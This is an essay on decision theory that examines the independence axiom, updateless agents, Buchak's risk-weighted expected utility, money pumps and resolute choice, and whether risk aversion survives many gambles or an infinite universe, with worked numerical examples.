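In December 2022, Scott Garrabrant argued in a LessWrong comment that expected utility maximisation is a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that once you have made an observation, you stop caring about the worlds where it came out differently. An updateless agent doesn't stop caring about them, so the arguments don't apply to it. Hammond's result, for example, covers only agents that ignore what can no longer happen. When someone pointed out that UDT is usually written in terms of expected utility, Garrabrant replied that it needn't be. The agent could start with any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence, and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest.

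Garrabrant gives an example of how such a ranking might be useful. Alice wants to live in Atlanta, and her husband Bob wants to live in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which would suit him much better than either city and would suit Alice about as well as Boston. They decide to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob gains so much in the California worlds that Alice should have her way in the others. Independence would require them to choose Boston over Atlanta as the alternative, since the chance of moving to California is the same either way. If the job falls through, they still follow the plan and move to Atlanta.

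Benja Fallenstein argued in 2012 that an agent choosing whole plans should still obey independence. She imagined a perfectly rational genie that makes a single choice between giant tables, each listing what to do in every possible situation. Suppose Omega is going to toss a coin, and a correct bet on heads pays $10,000 while a correct bet on tails pays $100. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega will have to leave before the toss, in which case you will probably get a book, whatever you bet. Heads is the better bet if Omega stays, and the bet makes no difference if Omega leaves, so you should bet on heads.

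A standard objection concerns a parent with two children and one car to give, who would rather toss a coin than pick a child. Fallenstein allows this preference, provided that getting the car by a coin toss counts as a different outcome from getting it by the parent's decision. She denies that the parent wants the 50 per cent probability itself. If that were the aim, asking the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better would work just as well, as long as the parent had no idea what the answer would be. Alice and Bob could defend their plan in the same way if, say, Alice would feel better treated in Atlanta after agreeing to California. Garrabrant's argument for the plan doesn't depend on any such difference between outcomes.

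*On The Independence Axiom* concedes that Fallenstein is right about the genie, but argues that real agents differ because they make decisions one after another while the consequences build up. A commenter objected that updateless agents stand outside time just as the genie does, so an essay that rejects the genie can't easily use them as support.

Still, the genie doesn't have to accept the independence axiom just because it chooses a whole plan, since it could also use Garrabrant's ranking of lotteries. Fallenstein gets the axiom from a further inference, that a bet is better overall because it is better if Omega stays and no worse if Omega leaves. This assumes that each possibility can be valued without looking at the other. Wei Dai had given the natural reason for that assumption in 2009, which is that only one possible world is actual. That reason doesn't apply if both worlds exist,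 but it counts against Alice and Bob's plan, because when the job falls through, Bob gives up Boston in return for a life in California that he never gets.

In a March 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Wei Dai wrote that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the axiom, and that his June 2009 post and Nesov's reply had informed it. He also answered Garrabrant, who had found it odd that anyone would formalise UDT with expected utility. The original version used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty, and even then Wei Dai had called it a "temporary placeholder" until somebody found the right way to handle such uncertainty. As far as he knew, nobody had yet.

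## Risk-weighted choice and the effect of a large universe

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a widely discussed alternative to plain averaging. For a gamble with two outcomes, her rule starts with the worse utility and adds part of the possible gain:

REU = worse utility + r(p) × (better utility − worse utility)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the risk function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p for every p between 0 and 1, the agent gives a possible gain less weight than its probability and is therefore averse to spread in utility. Hayden Wilkinson reports in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that Buchak considers r(p) = p² a reasonable attitude. An agent with this function values an even chance of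 10 or 0 at ¼ × 10 = 2.5, so it prefers a sure 4, although the gamble averages 5.

If a gamble has more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worst one and adds each further gain, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. When r(p) = p², the gamble's risk-weighted value is the average you would get by running it twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. With an even chance of 10 or 0, you keep 10 only if both runs win, which happens a quarter of the time.

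Buchak holds that utilities and probabilities don't settle how far a chance of doing well makes up for a risk of doing badly, and that people with the same aims may reasonably differ about this. According to Wilkinson, much of the theory's appeal is that it allows the Allais preferences. If r(p) = p² and utility is the square root of money in millions, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing is worth 0.99. In the other pair, the 10 per cent chance of five million is worth 0.022 and the 11 per cent chance of one million is worth 0.012. A fall from 100 to 99 per cent reduces r by about 0.02, more than nine times as much as a fall from 11 to 10 per cent.

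### Plans and money pumps

An agent that follows Buchak's rule may make a plan and later want to abandon it. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. Before the toss, planning to take the 4 gives an equal chance of 10 or 4, which is worth 4 + ¼ × 6 = 5.5. Planning to gamble gives a three-quarters chance of 10, which is worth 9/16 × 10, or about 5.63, so it is the better plan. But if the coin lands heads, the gamble is worth only ¼ × 10 = 2.5, and the agent prefers the sure 4.

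A trader can exploit this. Suppose the agent starts with the sure 4 on heads. Before the toss, the trader offers to replace it with the gamble for a fee of 0.05, and the agent accepts because 5.58 is more than 5.5. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers the 4 back for a fee of 1, and the agent accepts again because 3 is more than 2.5. The agent ends up with 2.95 after heads or 9.95 after tails, but it would have had 4 or 10 if it had refused both offers. Philosophers use the term "money pump" for a scheme like this, which gets the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

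Hammond showed that only an agent that satisfies independence can always keep its plans while ignoring what can no longer happen. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, Ihor Kendiukhov's sequel to his 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom*, explains that Hammond requires the agent to treat a choice the same way whether it stands alone or is part of a larger problem, and to do so across a very wide range of problems. The agent with the coin doesn't meet this requirement, since it would take the 4 if that choice stood alone but plans to gamble when there is also a chance of 10 on tails.

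Foresight protects the agent only partly. Suppose the agent already has the gamble on heads, and knows that after heads it can exchange it for the sure 4. It predicts that it will do so, and therefore values its prospects at 5.5. It would pay 0.05 before the toss to rule out the exchange, although it could keep the gamble for free by declining to exchange it. Kendiukhov had written that agents who predict their own later choices are safe from money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that they can still pay for what they could have had for free, and Kendiukhov accepted the correction.

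Kendiukhov's preferred answer is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out without reconsidering. With the trader, it buys the gamble for 0.05 and refuses to sell it back. With the free exchange, it keeps the gamble and pays nothing. If the agent knows in advance which offers are coming, they can't leave it worse off in every case than refusing them all, because refusing them all was an available plan and Buchak's rule would have ranked it above any plan that did worse in every case. This guarantee doesn't cover offers the agent failed to foresee.

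But after heads, the resolute agent gives up a sure 4 for a gamble that it would value at only 2.5 if it considered the gamble in isolation. Thornley, drawing on the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, put the objection as a dilemma. If the agent still prefers the 4, it is acting against its preferences, which seems irrational. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, the plan is no defense of the preferences it had before. Kendiukhov replied that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events, including what might have happened, and that these need not change when the coin lands.

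That reply is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that two agents with the same options and the same attitude to risk should choose differently because of a result that didn't occur. For a second agent that faces the same choice after heads but would have received nothing on tails, planning to take the 4 is worth 1 and planning to gamble is worth 0.63, so it should take the 4, unlike the first agent.

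Updateless agents also let such results count. A resolute agent follows a plan it has made, whereas an updateless agent may never have made one. An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging even if it first hears of the coin after it has landed. But being updateless doesn't determine an agent's attitude to risk. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* works through a version in which Omega asks for $100. If utility is proportional to money, an updateless agent that maximizes expected utility will pay whenever the prize is above $100, but one with the risk function r(p) = p² will pay only if it is above $300.

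### Many gambles at once

A resolute agent has to decide how much its plan should cover. If the plan includes every gamble the agent will ever face, or the gambles of many copies, risk aversion may make little difference. Suppose that n copies all make the same choice between a sure 4 each and an even chance of 10 or 0 each, and that they apply r(p) = p² to their total utility. The table gives the value of the gamble per copy, calculated here from Buchak's formula.

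| Number of copies | Each copy has its own coin | One coin decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 3.63 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 4.02 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 4.72 | 2.50 |

If each copy flips its own coin, the gamble becomes better than the sure 4 once there are eight copies. If 100 copies gamble twice, they might win 47 times in one run and 53 in the other, so the worse run is only slightly below average. If one coin decides the result for every copy, they all win or all lose, and the group faces the same risk as one agent. For the gamble to become better, the copies must also care about the total. If each applied the rule to its own result, the gamble would be worth 2.5 to each, however many there were.

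Stuart Armstrong proved a general result of this kind in *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009). In place of independence, he assumed that an agent never values a gamble above its average, and values it at close to its average if the spread is small enough relative to that average. He measured spread by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a result from the average. For example, exchanging the sure 4 for the gamble means winning 6 or losing 4, an average gain of 1 with a standard deviation of 5. Over 100 independent exchanges, the average total gain is 100 and the standard deviation is only 50, because the average grows in proportion to the number of exchanges and the standard deviation in proportion to its square root.

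Armstrong's theorem covers any series of independent gambles whose average gains all exceed some fixed positive amount and whose standard deviations all stay below some fixed limit. If the series is long enough, the agent must accept gambles that make up nearly all of the average gain on offer. It then behaves almost like an expected utility maximiser, even though the theorem does not assume the independence axiom.

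Kendiukhov objects that Armstrong's theorem applies only when results are added together. If an investor stakes everything on every bet, the results multiply instead. When each bet is equally likely to raise the investor's wealth by 50 per cent or cut it by 40 per cent, the average gain is 5 per cent, but one win and one loss leave only 90 per cent of the original sum. This is a good reason not to apply the theorem to compound investments, but it doesn't affect copies that each gamble with their own stake, because one copy's loss takes nothing from the others.

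In a story familiar to economists, Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Samuelson proved in 1963 that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every relevant level of wealth must also refuse the hundred. Some writers have concluded that refusing one bet is irrational, since the hundred are so attractive. Buchak's rule allows both of the colleague's choices. With r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, one bet is worth −$25 and a hundred are worth about $4,150.

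In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, H. Orri Stefánsson gives the strongest argument he can find that the colleague was inconsistent, which works backwards from the last bet. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, the colleague would refuse the hundredth. So he should prefer 99 bets to 100, and by the same reasoning 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Each step relies on Event-Wise Dominance, the principle that if you can divide the possibilities into events, and would prefer one option given each of them, you must prefer that option overall.

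Stefánsson replies that this principle is nearly as strong as the part of expected utility theory that defenders of risk aversion already reject, so using it against them begs the question. The principle is also less obvious than it looks, because a hundred bets turn out better than 99 when the hundredth bet wins, which gives the colleague a reason to want all hundred. But Stefánsson admits that rejecting the principle leaves a problem. The same bet may be bad on its own but good as part of a lifetime of bets, so someone who refuses it must explain why it should be judged on its own.

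Even someone who takes the wider view can remain averse to some risks. Wilkinson points out that a person makes only a finite number of decisions, and one may have stakes too high for the rest to offset. His examples include Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Such decisions are rare, but having the right theory matters most when making them.

### Evidential decision theory and other people's gambles

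Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that followers of evidential decision theory can't treat any moral choice as a one-off. Taking a risk to help someone is evidence that similar people elsewhere take similar risks. Evidential decision theory requires you to consider this evidence, so you should evaluate their gambles together with your own. This holds even if your choice is only weak evidence about each person, as long as there are enough of them.

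The argument covers only moral choices, because people acting for their own benefit may ignore distant strangers. Wilkinson assumes that the moral value of an outcome is the sum of the value of everything in it, and that distant events count as much as nearby ones. He also assumes that vast numbers of agents face choices with similar stakes and probabilities, that your choice is evidence about theirs, and that agents who tend to choose as you do outnumber those who tend to do the opposite. In the basic version, the results of these choices are independent.

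A critic might say that your inclinations already tell you what similar people will do, so your choice adds no evidence. Wilkinson answers that these people also resemble you in how they act on their inclinations, and you learn how you act on yours only by choosing.

A finite number of agents does not guarantee risk neutrality. Suppose you can rescue one person for certain, or spin a roulette wheel that has a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38 people. The wheel saves slightly more people on average, but with r(p) = p² a single spin is worth only 0.03 of a life. Wilkinson states that the wheel is the better option with 1,000 spins. That is correct for an agent that maximises the expected square root of the number saved, but Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² requires about 16,500. Other risk functions require many more, and an agent that considered only the worst possible total would never choose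 the wheel, because every spin might fail. Agents can also continue to prefer one of two options with equal averages. In the table, the gamble's value approaches 5 without reaching it, so those copies would always prefer a sure 5.

Wilkinson therefore relies on the infinite case. Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many agents almost exactly like you. The total value is then infinite whatever you choose, so he compares outcomes region by region. He draws a sphere around a starting point and adds up the differences in value between the two outcomes inside it. One outcome is better if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead as the sphere grows, wherever the starting point. When results are independent, the option with the higher average does this with probability 1, so even the most cautious agent should choose it. If the averages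 are equal, the lead generally keeps changing, and this method ranks neither option above the other.

Wilkinson thinks that a moderate probability of an infinite universe is enough, unless you would give up a moderate chance of an infinite gain to avoid a finite loss.

Stefánsson's criticism of the backwards argument doesn't apply here, because Wilkinson needs only the much weaker principle that an outcome certain to be better is preferable, which Buchak also accepts. Under evidential decision theory, the agent can't consider its own gamble in isolation, which also answers the question Stefánsson left open, at least for moral choices.

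### When results are correlated

The assumption that results are independent is harder to defend. Wilkinson notes that if a risky way of helping people works for you, this may be evidence that it works for others. He replies with a theorem by Sergei Bernstein, which extends the law of large numbers to correlated results. The theorem requires the results to have bounded variance and their correlation to fall towards zero as agents get further apart. Wilkinson finds both conditions plausible.

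Independence is a reasonable assumption for luck and local circumstances, but some facts are the same everywhere. For instance, a drug that cures one patient should also cure a distant patient whose body works in the same way. Suppose such a fact gives every agent either an 80 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of winning 10, and you consider the two equally likely. A single gamble still has an even chance of success and is worth 2.5. If a vast number of agents gamble, they will average either 8 or 2 each. The value per agent then approaches 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.5, and no number of agents can raise it to 4.

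In the infinite case, too, the gamble produces the better outcome if the fact is favourable, and the sure 4 does if it is unfavourable. Since neither option is certain to do better, Wilkinson's argument doesn't require the agent to gamble. A follower of evidential decision theory can therefore remain averse to risks that depend on facts of this kind, though not to independent risks, such as a bet on a roulette wheel.

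Neither Armstrong nor Wilkinson discusses updateless agents, but it is natural to infer that similar reasoning applies to them. An updateless agent's policy determines what all of its copies do, so it chooses many gambles at once without needing evidence about anyone else. If it adds up its copies' utility and applies Buchak's rule to the total, the figures in the table also hold for it. But UDT doesn't require it to add up utility this way. The cautious agent in the two-world example judges a policy by its worst world, and the more worlds with independent coins there are, the more likely it is that at least one does badly. A bet on a digit of π works like the single coin in the table, so even an agent that adds up utility across its copies faces as much risk with a million copies as with one.
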